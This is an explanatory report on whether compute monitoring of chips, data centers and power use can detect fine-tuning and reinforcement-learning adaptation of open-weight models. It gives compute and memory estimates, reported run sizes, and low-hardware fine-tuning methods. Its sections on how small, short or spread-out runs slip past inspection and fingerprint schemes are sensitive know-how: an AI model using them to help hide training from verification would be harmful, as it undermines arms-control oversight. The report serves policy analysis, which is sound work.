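# Whether compute monitoring can detect the fine-tuning and adaptation of AI models

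## What adapting a model involves and what compute monitoring looks for

Compute-based monitoring means checking AI activity through chips, data centers, power use or computing customers, without inspecting the model or its data. It interests governments and researchers because the largest AI models are trained in a small number of very large facilities, which are hard to hide. An agreement limiting that kind of training could rely on chip counts and power meters, much as nuclear agreements rely on tracking uranium. But most organizations that want an AI model for a particular job, such as a hospital, a bank or an army, don't train one from scratch. They train a finished model a little further, which may take one server a few hours. Whether monitoring designed for large training runs can detect these small ones depends on what each computes, what traces it leaves and whose machines it uses.

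### From base model to adapted model

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple arithmetic units whose connections each have a numerical strength called a weight. During training, the developer feeds in text, compares the network's prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Pre-training is the first and largest round of training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators (chips built for AI arithmetic, usually GPUs). The result is a base model, stored as a file of weights. Some developers publish this file, and anyone can then download the model, known as an open-weight model, and run it on their own hardware. The developer cannot withdraw copies that people have downloaded.

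Post-training is all training that follows a model's first training, and fine-tuning is post-training on a chosen set of examples to specialize the model. People use "fine-tuning" loosely. In *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026) found it applied to updating every weight, updating only some layers, and training a small add-on. They also point out that a model's first training and its later retraining share one mechanism and differ only in goal and data, which matters a good deal when trying to tell them apart from outside. The wider term "adaptation run" covers any further training that changes an existing model's behavior, from the lightest add-on to heavy reinforcement learning. Rewriting a prompt or attaching a searchable library also changes what a model produces, but involves no training.

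Full fine-tuning repeats the pre-training procedure on a smaller dataset and can change every weight. For each matrix of weights, the computer does three multiplications that take about the same amount of computation: one carries the text forward through the network, one carries the error back, and one works out how the matrix should change. During the run, memory has to hold the weights, along with a correction and running averages for each weight, often at higher precision than the finished model needs. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study from an American AI company, puts the usual requirement at roughly ten times as many accelerators as running the same model takes. The run produces a second complete set of weights, as large as the first.

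LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones, called an adapter. The model replaces a weight matrix W with W + γBA, where B and A are two thin matrices and γ is a constant. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights, while B and A together contain about 131,000 at a common setting (rank 16). LoRA mainly saves memory. It skips most of the third multiplication but still performs the other two, so it needs slightly more than two thirds of the arithmetic of full fine-tuning. The frozen weights must still fit in memory, so people often use quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Mixture-of-experts models need especially large amounts of memory relative to their computation, because they use only part of their parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word).

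The run produces a small file, the adapter, that is easy to move. To use it, one loads it together with the base model or merges the two into a single set of weights, according to documentation from the cloud company AWS. Thinking Machines found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets but fell behind when the dataset exceeded the adapter's capacity. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that the two methods change the weight matrices in structurally different ways, though this may not matter to someone who only wants a specialized model.

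In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own training material. It answers a question many times, a scoring procedure grades each answer, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores may reflect human preferences or, in mathematics and coding, an automatic check. The computer alternates between inference, the ordinary use of a model to generate text, and weight updates, and finally stores either a full set of weights or an adapter. Each answer provides very little information, about one bit in the methods that Thinking Machines tested, and even the smallest possible adapter learned mathematics problems as well as full fine-tuning did. Training can still require a lot of computation, because the model may have to write thousands of tokens for each bit.

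Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The teacher first answers a set of questions, possibly on another company's machines. These answers have to be stored until the student goes through ordinary fine-tuning on them, which produces its new weights. The set can be small. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger one.

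### Why monitors count chips

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief, gives five reasons to focus verification on computing power: advanced AI requires it, large amounts of it are physically detectable, a state can withhold it (unlike an idea), it can be measured, and few companies own or make it. Training compute is measured in total floating-point operations (FLOP), and chip speed in FLOP per second. Analysts often express a site's capacity in H100-equivalents, after Nvidia's H100 accelerator. US export rules grade chips by total processing performance (TPP), which combines operations per second with the bit length of those operations.

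Shavit (2023) turned this reasoning into a design for compute monitoring in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla is a 2022 language model). The design assumes that the most capable, and therefore most dangerous, models need hundreds or thousands of specialized chips, connected by fast links and running together for weeks or months. Few factories can make these chips, and data-center operators buy most of them. Anyone who wants to break a rule on large training runs must therefore acquire chips that others can count.

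The design intervenes in three places. In the supply chain, an international consortium keeps a directory of who owns each chip, starting at the factory. On the chip, built-in software interrupts the work at random moments, copies the part of the model in memory and records a digital fingerprint of the copy. In the data center, the developer keeps a transcript of every training run, with its data, settings and intermediate weights. Inspectors pick chips at random, read the fingerprints and demand the transcript that accounts for each one. Short segments of the training are then rerun on a machine that both sides trust, to test whether the transcript is genuine. The inspectors never see the raw data, but they can have agreed tests run on it, such as a check for code for cyberattacks. The order of the steps is important, because inspectors can check the data only if the chips have been counted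 first. Shavit left hard problems unsolved, above all how to reliably expose a forged transcript.

The number of chip inspections needed to catch a run depends heavily on the run's size. A run that needs H FLOP and lasts T days occupies at least H/(*a*T) chips, where *a* is the FLOP each chip delivers per day. If the owner has C chips, a randomly chosen one took part with probability H/(*a*TC), and the chance that *s* random inspections all miss the run is (1 − H/(*a*TC))^*s*. (Shavit also allows for chips that took part but saved no fingerprint.) By this formula, a run that uses one chip in ten thousand takes about a thousand times as many inspections to catch as one that uses one chip in ten.

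An adaptation run can fail nearly every condition on which this rests. It may use a handful of chips or only one. It may be over quickly: in Shavit's worked example each chip saves a copy once every ten days on average, so a run of a few hours on one server will usually finish before any of its chips has saved anything. The chips need not be scarce, since small training jobs can run on the graphics cards in gaming computers, which Shavit leaves out of the scheme altogether. Nor does a job that fits on one machine need fast connections between clusters of chips, one of the features by which MIRI's *Summary* of verification methods expects large-scale training to stand out. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, advocates an international halt to the development of more powerful AI.)

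Shavit suggests that every training run should start from random weights produced by a known procedure, so that nobody can pass off one long forbidden run as a series of short ones. An adaptation run starts from trained weights, so this rule would forbid all fine-tuning if applied strictly. A version that allowed fine-tuning would need another way to establish where the starting weights came from.

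Adapting a model still takes an accelerator, memory and electricity, and heavy reinforcement learning on a large model can reach the scale of a large training run, where Shavit's reasoning applies again. Shavit deliberately leaves small-scale training and the fine-tuning of existing large models out of the framework because enforcement would mean policing people's personal computers, but concedes that both can do substantial harm. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, also consider only activities that use thousands of high-end chips for months. They add that verification methods often rely on sampling and approximation, and so may be unable to tell a small violation from statistical noise.

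### Four places where a run can happen

In the first setting, a person or organization downloads an open-weight model and trains it on their own hardware, with no outside company handling the job. The possible traces are the chip purchase, the download and the electricity use. A monitor can learn little from the purchase if the chips are ordinary consumer cards. Location verification, a technical check of where a chip is, could at most show that the chip is where its owner said it would be.

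A customer who rents a server controls the software, but a cloud company owns the machine. The company knows the account name, the payment, the type and number of chips, and the length of the rental, and it may be able to measure power draw or processor load. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules would require it to establish who the customer is and sometimes what the customer does.

In hosted fine-tuning, the customer uploads examples and the provider trains the customer's version of a model on its own machines. The provider therefore holds the training data, which cannot be recovered from power measurements. But a provider that reads the examples is inspecting content rather than monitoring compute.

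The fourth setting is a data center under inspection, where the operator has agreed to meters, logs or chip counts and inspectors do not rely on the operator's word. Baker and colleagues divide the inspectors' job into confirming that declared uses are accurately described and that there are no undeclared ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes two main ways to establish that a group of chips is not involved in a large training run: showing that the chips are incapable of it, or accounting for a large enough share of their working hours. The second test is sensible for large runs, but it leaves some hours unexplained, and an adaptation run may fit within them.

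### Site, activity and purpose

People debating whether compute monitoring works often conflate three questions: whether a computing site exists, whether it is training a model, and whether the training is for a forbidden purpose. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024), a paper on civilian and military uses of AI, draws much the same distinctions. Evidence that answers one of these questions may be useless for answering the next.

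Satellite images, electricity supply and chip registers can help show whether a site exists. Baker and colleagues write that it is "a large leap" from there to knowing how the site is used. The type of chip does not show whether a site trains AI models or only runs them, because most chips that run models can also train them, according to MIRI.

Detecting training is a problem of workload classification, which means inferring from physical or telemetry signals whether a chip is training a model, running one or doing something else. A high and steady power draw is weak evidence of training by itself. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists climate simulation, molecular dynamics and financial modelling as work that power monitoring alone cannot separate from AI training. Finer measurements can provide stronger evidence. Chips training one model together repeat the same cycle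 of work in step, which gives the power draw of the whole facility a rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) present a method that follows this rhythm as it drifts. They tested it on simulated power data, with an operator who may be trying to hide the training. Any such test has a false-positive rate, the share of innocent cases that it wrongly flags, and even a low rate produces many false alarms when innocent cases are very common.

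Even if compute monitoring could detect training perfectly, it would not show what the training was for. Suppose two teams fine-tune the same open-weight model on the same server with datasets of the same length, one made of radiology reports and the other of artillery manuals. The number of operations depends on the size of the weight matrices and the number of tokens, not on what the tokens mean, so memory use, running time and power draw can match as well. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (2024) relies on this similarity when it treats the success of fine-tuning in medicine, finance and chip design as strong evidence that it would work for the US Army. Shavit similarly argues that large training runs for social benefit and for criminal misuse need the same hardware and differ at most in code and data.

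Hickey thinks hardware can help somewhat in identifying military models, since battlefield equipment needs durable chips more than fast ones. This helps to identify where a model will run, but much less where it was trained, and Hickey grants that intelligence processing and military research could use off-the-shelf chips. A customer's identity can also suggest a military purpose, though a defense ministry may fine-tune a model for administrative work such as sorting invoices. The best evidence of purpose is the fine-tuning data, which Hickey expects to reveal more about an actor than pre-training data because it is smaller and more specific. Baker and colleagues accordingly treat a limit on military models as a rule about data, such as a restriction on training with weapons data, and warn that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow applications.

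Arms control has faced the same difficulty in biology. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that one fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) conclude more generally in *Dual Use Deception* that an agreement requires better intelligence or more intrusive inspections as military use becomes harder to tell from civilian use. For fine-tuning, more intrusive inspection means reading the training data, and a monitor who cannot tell beforehand which runs are military would also have to read the data of civilian users such as hospitals and banks.

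## Calculations of the compute an adaptation run needs

How visible an adaptation run can be depends first on how much computing it takes, and anyone who knows the size of the model and of the training set can estimate that in advance. The usual rule is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

Active parameters are the weights that a model uses for each token. A "dense" model uses all of its weights, while a mixture-of-experts model uses only a fraction. The 6 comes from the three matrix multiplications that full fine-tuning performs for each weight matrix. Each takes one multiplication and one addition per weight per token, which makes six operations in total.

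LoRA reduces the 6 operations per parameter per token to slightly more than 4. For a matrix with N rows and N columns, Thinking Machines counts 3N² multiply-adds per token in full fine-tuning and 2N² + 6NR with LoRA, where R is the adapter's rank and 6NR is the compute used to train the adapter. With N = 4,096 and R = 16, LoRA needs 67.4% of the compute of full fine-tuning. Neither count includes attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the others in the text. Attention can add substantially to the compute when the texts are long.

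Converting FLOP into GPU-hours requires an estimate of how fast chips run in practice. An H100 can theoretically perform 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data. The examples below assume 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, about 40% of the peak, so one GPU-hour yields 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP.

That speed is good but realistic. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that pre-training took 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens on H800s, a variant of the H100 with slower connections between chips. The model has 37 billion active parameters, so by the formula each chip delivered about 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. Less careful teams will do worse. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that pre-training and fine-tuning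 on H800s run at 15 to 35% of the chips' peak speed.

### Three worked examples

Full fine-tuning of a dense model with 13 billion parameters on 100 million tokens, roughly the text of 750 novels, needs 6 × 13 billion × 100 million, or about 8 × 10^18 FLOP. That takes 5 to 6 GPU-hours, or about 40 minutes on a server with eight H100s. LoRA would cut the compute time to under 4 GPU-hours. Even at 15% of the chips' peak speed, full fine-tuning would occupy the server for less than two hours, so the uncertainty about chip speed hardly matters here.

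Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists 2.8 trillion parameters for the open-weight model, of which 104 billion are active. Training it on the same 100 million tokens takes about 6 × 10^19 FLOP, or 43 GPU-hours, if the hardware has enough memory to hold the whole model. That is only eight times as much computation as the first model needs, although Kimi K3 is more than 200 times as large.

A run of 10^23 FLOP takes about 69,000 GPU-hours, which is a year on eight GPUs or just under three days on 1,000. To use that much compute on Kimi K3, a developer would have to train it on about 160 billion tokens, 1,600 times the size of the dataset in the other two examples.

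Reinforcement learning needs a different calculation, because the model first has to write the text it trains on. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, a third of what training on it takes, so the multiplier rises from 6 to 8 if the model trains on everything it writes. The chips also run less efficiently. Denain and Wu assume 5 to 20% of peak performance for reinforcement learning in their main text, and 1 to 10% in their appendix. At 5 to 20%, each token takes roughly three to eleven times as many GPU-hours as in the examples above. The number of tokens is also harder to predict, because it depends on the length of the model's answers.

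### What developers have reported

Until recently, adapting a model took much less compute than pre-training it. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) found in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that fine-tuning always took less than 10% of the training compute in three older families of fine-tuned models (Bloomz, Flan and Minerva). For DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, all post-training took 5,000 of the 2.788 million GPU-hours used to train the model, or under 0.2%.

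Reinforcement learning quickly increased the compute used after pre-training. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model built on V3, at 100,000 H800-hours. That is twenty times the compute used for V3's post-training, but only 3.75% of that used for its pre-training. The paper also cites a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute from OpenAI's o1 to o3. CTV News reported in September 2025 that the finished R1 model had cost $294,000 to train on 512 H800s. At the $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek assumed for V3, this would be 147,000 GPU-hours, or about twelve days on those chips.

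In their largest run, Khatri and colleagues trained a model of only 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's newer and faster GB200 chips. Model size is therefore a poor guide to how much compute reinforcement learning uses. A developer can keep generating answers and training on them for as long as the model improves.

Most published runs are much smaller. In *CERO* (2026), a study of how to distribute practice answers among problems, training a 4-billion-parameter model on 256,000 answers took about 36 GPU-hours. *GameSmith* (2026) trained models by having them play games against themselves. Its twelve self-play runs took about 9,100 GPU-hours in total, and each fitted on a single server with eight GPUs. Its sixteen distillation runs took 360 GPU-hours in total, so a self-play run took, on average, over thirty times as many GPU-hours as a distillation run.

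### Cursor's training on top of Kimi K2.5

The largest known case comes from Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool. In March 2026 it launched a coding model called Composer 2. Users soon noticed references in it to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, and Cursor confirmed that it had built on Kimi. Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, said the base model accounted for roughly a quarter of the total compute, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). For the successor, Composer 2.5, which uses the same base, 85% of the compute went into Cursor's additional training, according to Cursor's *Composer* page.

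Neither statement includes an absolute number, but the size of the base model allows a rough estimate. The technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model with 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens of pre-training, which implies about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Moonshot then trained K2 further on images and text to produce K2.5. According to the blog Build Fast with AI's reading of a Cursor chart, this second stage used as much compute as the first, which would bring K2.5's total to 6 × 10^24 FLOP. If K2.5 took between 3 and 6 × 10^24 FLOP, Cursor's part of Composer 2 took about 0.9 to 1.8 × 10^25, and its part of Composer 2.5 about 1.7 to 3.4 × 10^25. Cursor's part of Composer 2 alone would occupy 10,000 H100s for four to seven weeks.

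These estimates could easily be too high. Cursor hasn't said whether its shares refer to FLOP, GPU-hours or money, and since reinforcement learning uses chips inefficiently, a share of GPU-hours would overstate the share of FLOP. Robinson was also answering criticism that Cursor had not acknowledged Kimi's contribution, so he had a reason to stress his company's own. However, Moonshot itself described Cursor's work as "high-compute RL training" in a post that Willison (2026) quotes. Even if the true figure were a fifth of the lower estimate for Composer 2, it would be close to 2 × 10^24 FLOP, far above any other figure in this section.

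The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) contains no FLOP total, but it describes the training. Cursor first continued pre-training Kimi K2.5 on a large dataset of mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks, updating all the weights. The model's score on Cursor's own benchmark rose from 36.0 to 61.3, compared with 63.9 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

The GPUs were in three regions. Clusters in the United States and Europe generated the answers and needed no direct connection to the cluster that updated the weights. After each step, they downloaded only the changes to the weights from ordinary cloud storage, which came to a few gigabytes for a model with a trillion parameters. So even a very large adaptation run doesn't have to take place in one building, although the part that updates the weights benefits from closely connected chips.

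### Failed attempts, data generation and testing

The formula covers one successful run. Developers usually need several attempts to find settings that work, and they may also have to generate data and test the results. Denain and Wu found that final training runs accounted for 9.6% of research spending on compute at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. These are shares of money rather than FLOP, and they come from companies that develop new models.

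Someone who adapts an existing model with a published recipe can skip much of this work. For instance, Thinking Machines found that the best learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) for LoRA was consistently about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, which saves others a search. Even if the 13-billion-parameter example needed ten times its calculated compute, it would take only about seven hours on one server.

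Compute for generating data is calculated as it is for ordinary use of a model. Kimi K3 would need about 2 × 10^19 FLOP to write 100 million tokens, a third of what full fine-tuning on them would take. Some of this work may happen on other companies' machines. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of training models to carry out multi-step tasks, used 3,500 H100-hours to generate tasks and training environments and spent about another $2,800 on access to closed models. Failed runs, pilots and calibration took only about 1,000 GPU-hours, compared with 48,000 for the original experiments. *GameSmith* used only about 580 of its roughly 14,000 GPU-hours for testing.

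Many separate runs can raise the total compute without making any single run larger. The experiments in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* took about 61,000 H100-hours, nearly as much as the 10^23 FLOP example. Over half of that went into 324 separate runs, which averaged about 100 GPU-hours each. A monitor looking for one long run on many chips would miss these runs, but one who added up a customer's usage over several months would at least see a heavy user.

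### The range of sizes

The table puts the calculated and reported runs on one scale. The chips differ, so the comparison is only approximate.

| Run | GPU-hours | Time on one eight-GPU server |
|---|---|---|
| 13-billion-parameter model, 100 million tokens (calculated) | 5–6 | 40 minutes |
| Distillation in *GameSmith*, average | 23 | 3 hours |
| Reinforcement learning in *CERO* | 36 | 4.5 hours |
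| Kimi K3, 100 million tokens (calculated, if memory allows) | 43 | 5.5 hours |
| Self-play in *GameSmith*, average | 760 | 4 days |
| DeepSeek-V3, all post-training | 5,000 | 26 days |
| Any run of 10^23 FLOP (calculated) | 69,000 | 1 year |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero; largest run by Khatri and colleagues | 100,000 | 1.4 years |
| Cursor's part of Composer 2 (estimated) | 6–12 million | 90–180 years |

Compute grows by about six orders of magnitude from the first row to the last, and Composer 2.5 may extend the range to nearly seven. The range has no obvious lower limit. The first example would take a single GPU about three minutes if it used 1 million tokens instead of 100 million.

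Only the top of this range resembles the runs that monitoring was designed for. Baker and colleagues had in mind thousands of high-end chips working for months, and 1,000 H100s produce about 10^24 FLOP in a month. Cursor's training used more than that. DeepSeek-R1 is a borderline case because its training used 512 chips, in line with the hundreds that Shavit's scheme assumes, but for only perhaps twelve days. The fine-tuning examples and the typical research runs are four to five orders of magnitude below 10^24 FLOP.

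For runs of intermediate size, the developer can partly choose what a monitor could see. A run of 10^23 FLOP looks like a small version of a frontier training run if it occupies 1,000 GPUs for three days, but like one busy server if it is spread over a year on eight GPUs. Few developers would wait that long for a commercial product.

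## Tests of how little hardware large open models can be adapted on

Training Kimi K3 on 100 million tokens would take only about 43 GPU-hours, provided that the hardware can hold the model. For the largest open models, having enough memory is usually harder than having enough computing power. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, while Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.4 TB even at 4 bits each. Several groups have tested how far developers can work around this memory requirement with fewer or cheaper chips.

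### What fills memory during training

Memory has to hold the weights, the correction to each weight being trained (the gradient), and the data the update procedure carries from one step to the next (the optimizer state). Adam, the most common optimizer, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. Developers usually also keep a 32-bit copy of every weight, because rounding to 16 bits would lose many of the small adjustments. Together these take about 16 bytes per parameter. LoRA needs most of this memory only for the small adapter, and developers can store the frozen weights at 4 bits (half a byte) each.

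| | Bytes per parameter | 70-billion-parameter model | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights at 16 bits | 2 | 140 GB | 5.6 TB |
| Gradients | 2 | 140 GB | 5.6 TB |
| 32-bit copy of the weights | 4 | 280 GB | 11.2 TB |
| Adam's running averages | 8 | 560 GB | 22.4 TB |
| **Full fine-tuning, total** | **16** | **1.12 TB** | **44.8 TB** |
| **LoRA, weights at 4 bits** | **0.5** | **35 GB** | **1.4 TB** |

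Full fine-tuning would therefore fill the memory of 14 H100s for the 70-billion-parameter model and 560 for Kimi K3. With LoRA, the smaller model fits on one H100 with memory left over. At rank 16, the adapter and its gradients and optimizer state add only about 3 GB.

Developers can use fewer than the conventional 16 bytes per parameter. Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MegaTrain*, omit the 32-bit copy and count 12 bytes, or 840 GB for 70 billion parameters. Engineers at the AI company Applied Compute store Adam's averages at 16 bits, and their full training checkpoint of Kimi K3, the saved state from which a run can resume, takes up about 28 TB, or 10 bytes per parameter (Feng and Bertoncini, 2026, *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3*). The 4-bit figure is slightly too low in practice. Kimi K3's published weights take up 1.56 TB because some layers stay at 16 bits and the 4-bit format needs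 extra scaling factors.

Memory must also hold activations, the intermediate results that the network computes from the text and uses again when it carries the error back. Their size depends on how many tokens a GPU processes at once. With about 100,000 tokens per GPU, a single operation in Kimi K3's layers filled more than 100 GB until Feng and Bertoncini rewrote it to store a sixth as much. A developer who is short of memory can process fewer tokens at a time, or discard activations and recompute them later, though this makes training somewhat slower.

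### Ordinary memory in place of GPU memory

A server also has ordinary memory (RAM), which is slower than GPU memory but much cheaper per gigabyte. MegaTrain keeps the weights, gradients and optimizer state in RAM and uses the GPU only for calculation. It copies one layer's weights to the GPU, does the arithmetic, sends the gradients back and discards the weights, while the next layer's weights are being copied. The server's main processor performs the Adam update. In one experiment, Yuan and colleagues added layers to grow a model from 7.6 to 43 billion parameters, and the GPU memory set aside for it stayed at 3.83 GB.

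MegaTrain could train all the weights of a 120-billion-parameter model with one H200 (an H100 with more memory) and 1.5 TB of RAM. *Horizon-LM* (2026) describes the same result on the same hardware. MegaTrain also trained a 14-billion-parameter model on an RTX 3090, a 2020 gaming card with 24 GB of memory, in a workstation with 251 GB of RAM. Training ran at 341 tokens per second, so 100 million tokens would take about three and a half days. Eight H100s would need roughly 40 minutes to train a model of nearly the same size on that many tokens.

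KTransformers, an open-source project, divides the work differently to fine-tune much larger mixture-of-experts models with LoRA. It keeps the experts, the blocks that hold most of such a model's weights, in RAM and has the main processor do their arithmetic, while the GPUs handle attention. *KTransformers Fine-Tuning × LLaMA-Factory Integration*, a technical note by the project's developers, KVCache-AI, on using it with a popular fine-tuning tool, reports LoRA training of DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter V3 in 70 GB of GPU memory and 1.2 to 1.3 TB of RAM. The RAM comes to about two bytes per parameter, so the developers hadn't even compressed the weights to 4 bits.

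They present this as a method for two to four RTX 4090s, gaming cards with 24 GB each. Their quality tests used two 4090s with 48 GB each. Nvidia doesn't sell a 48 GB version, so someone must have modified the cards. Moonshot AI's deployment guide for the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 describes a similar setup with two RTX 4090s, 1.97 TB of RAM and 200 GB of disk space used as extra memory.

Both setups are slow. DeepSeek-V3 trained at about 40 tokens per second and Kimi K2.5 at about 45. At 40 tokens per second, 100 million tokens would take 29 days. But 1,000 examples of 512 tokens each would take three and a half hours, and some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on 1,000 examples or fewer. The software is improving. The notes for KVCache-AI's April 2026 release, *KTransformers v0.6.1*, report that it needs about half as much RAM as the old version and trains 6 to 12 times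 as fast as ZeRO-Offload, an established method of moving training data into RAM. These figures come from the developers' own benchmarks and depend on the model and hardware.

The machine in these tests has an Intel server processor and more than a terabyte of RAM, far more than a gaming PC has. At the $5 to $12 per gigabyte that Yuan and colleagues assume, the RAM would cost roughly $6,500 to $16,000. A small company could afford that, and so could many individuals.

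### Tests on data-center accelerators

Developers with more hardware choose much larger setups. HuiyingLi's *Finetune Kimi K2.5 VL in NeMo Automodel*, a post for users of Nvidia's training software, gives a recipe for Kimi K2.5 on 32 servers with eight H100s each. Those 256 chips have about 20 TB of memory, enough for the 16 TB that full fine-tuning of a trillion parameters needs under the 16-byte rule. Nvidia's *Fine-Tune Large MoE LLMs* lists 256 H100s for GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, and 64 for two smaller models. Nvidia has tested these configurations, but smaller ones may work.

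The best-documented run on Kimi K3 comes from LMSYS, which develops open-source software for running models. Its *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* describes 12 hours of reinforcement learning with LoRA on 64 Nvidia GB300 GPUs, in 16 servers of four. Each GPU has 277 GiB of memory. The same GPUs alternated between generating answers and training on them. The 4-bit copy of the model used to generate answers stayed in GPU memory throughout, and after each step the trainer sent it only the updated adapter.

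The run took 768 GPU-hours but involved little training. It had 60 steps of 64 answers, each at most 4,096 tokens long, for a total of at most 16 million tokens. By the formula for reinforcement learning, generating and training on that many tokens would take about nine H100-hours if the chips ran at the speed assumed for ordinary fine-tuning, so computation can account for only a small part of the 768 hours. LMSYS needed many GPUs mainly because the trainer used 16-bit weights, which alone take up 5.6 TB.

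### Kimi K3 on a single server

Kimi K3 can run on newer eight-GPU servers, although people sometimes describe it as too large for any server of that size. It is too large for eight H100s, which have 640 GB between them, and for eight H200s, which have 1.13 TB. The cloud company Hyperstack used 32 H100s to run it. AMD (2026) ran the model on eight of its MI355X accelerators, which have 288 GiB each. The weights took 191 GiB per GPU, and AMD calculates that 83 GiB would remain after loading a text of a million tokens. Dell also lists an eight-GPU server with Nvidia B300s as compatible on its page for the model.

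AMD only tested running the model. The spare memory, about 660 GiB across the server, could probably hold an adapter, its optimizer state and the activations for small batches, so LoRA training on the 4-bit weights looks feasible. Runpod, which rents out servers with eight B300s for about $72 an hour, lists LoRA fine-tuning of Kimi K3 as available on them but reports no test of it. If it works at the speed assumed for the 43 GPU-hour example, that run would cost about $400. Full fine-tuning needs 28 TB or more, far more than the memory of such a server, so most of that data would have to be stored elsewhere.

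Kimi K3 is too large for ordinary desktop machines. In a desktop test, the software company Fixstars fine-tuned models of up to 120 billion parameters, using one RTX PRO 6000 workstation card with 96 GB of memory for the largest. Kimi K3's weights would fill more than sixteen of those cards.

### How good the adapted models were

A training run can fit in memory and still produce a poor model. MegaTrain offers the best evidence that saving memory need not reduce quality. After training on a set of mathematics problems, its 14-billion-parameter model answered 92.5% of held-out problems correctly, up from 37.6%. Two established methods that also use RAM scored within 0.2 percentage points of that result. The comparison covers only models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and the held-out problems came from the same dataset as the training problems.

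KVCache-AI reports that fine-tuning raised DeepSeek-V3's score from 58% to 79% on multiple-choice questions from AfriMed-QA, an African medical dataset. A 14-billion-parameter model rose from 6% to 48% on the same questions. Since 6% is well below what guessing would score, the smaller model must often have failed to answer in the expected format before fine-tuning, and much of its gain may come from learning that format. The developers say they tested single datasets with at most 20,000 examples, to show that the system works at all. They did not compare their DeepSeek-V3 with one fine-tuned conventionally on data-center chips.

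In the LMSYS run, Kimi K3's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 13 to 23 out of 30 and was still improving at the end. The gain is hard to interpret because Kimi K3 always reasons at length before answering, and LMSYS counted correct solutions as misses if they ran past the 4,096-token limit. The higher score may be due as much to shorter answers as to better mathematics. The problems had also been public for two years.

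Other demonstrations show even less. The Kimi K2.5 recipe on 256 H100s used questions about medical images, but the post shows only a loss curve, in which the model's error on its training examples fell. Feng and Bertoncini write that Kimi K3 took 50 steps and under a day to match a model of about 300 billion parameters on a coding task, while the smaller model had needed several days. They don't give the task, the score or the number of GPUs. *Make Kimi K3 Yours*, by Fireworks AI, which sells fine-tuning, shows Kimi K3 learning a number puzzle and a simple grid game through LoRA. Fireworks recommends full fine-tuning for a new language or domain, or for many unrelated tasks at once.

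Nearly all these results come from people promoting their own software, chips or services, and none of them shows whether the adapted model lost other abilities. They are good evidence that a run fits on certain hardware, because a run that doesn't fit crashes, but weak evidence that someone with two gaming cards could produce a reliable military or medical model.

### Which of these chips US export rules control

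Export control classification number (ECCN) 3A090 covers fast AI chips, which exporters need a license or an applicable exception to send to China. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set out its present structure. The main limit is a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. TPP can be estimated by multiplying a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the operations. An H100 reaches about 15,800, more than three times the limit. PC Gamer's *US Gov sanctions won't impact Nvidia's RTX 4090D shipping to China* applies the limit to gaming cards. The rule can also cover slower chips that pack enough performance into a small area, but only if the maker designed or marketed them for data centers.

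Consumer cards are therefore not automatically exempt. The RTX 4090 is over the limit, while the RTX 4090D, a slightly slower version for China, is under it. The RTX 3090 that trained a 14-billion-parameter model has a TPP of about 2,300. Enforcement has begun to reach shops. TechSpot's *Buying an RTX 5090 from Micro Center now means signing a form* (2026) reports a customer's account of having to promise that a PC with Nvidia's fastest gaming card would stay in the United States.

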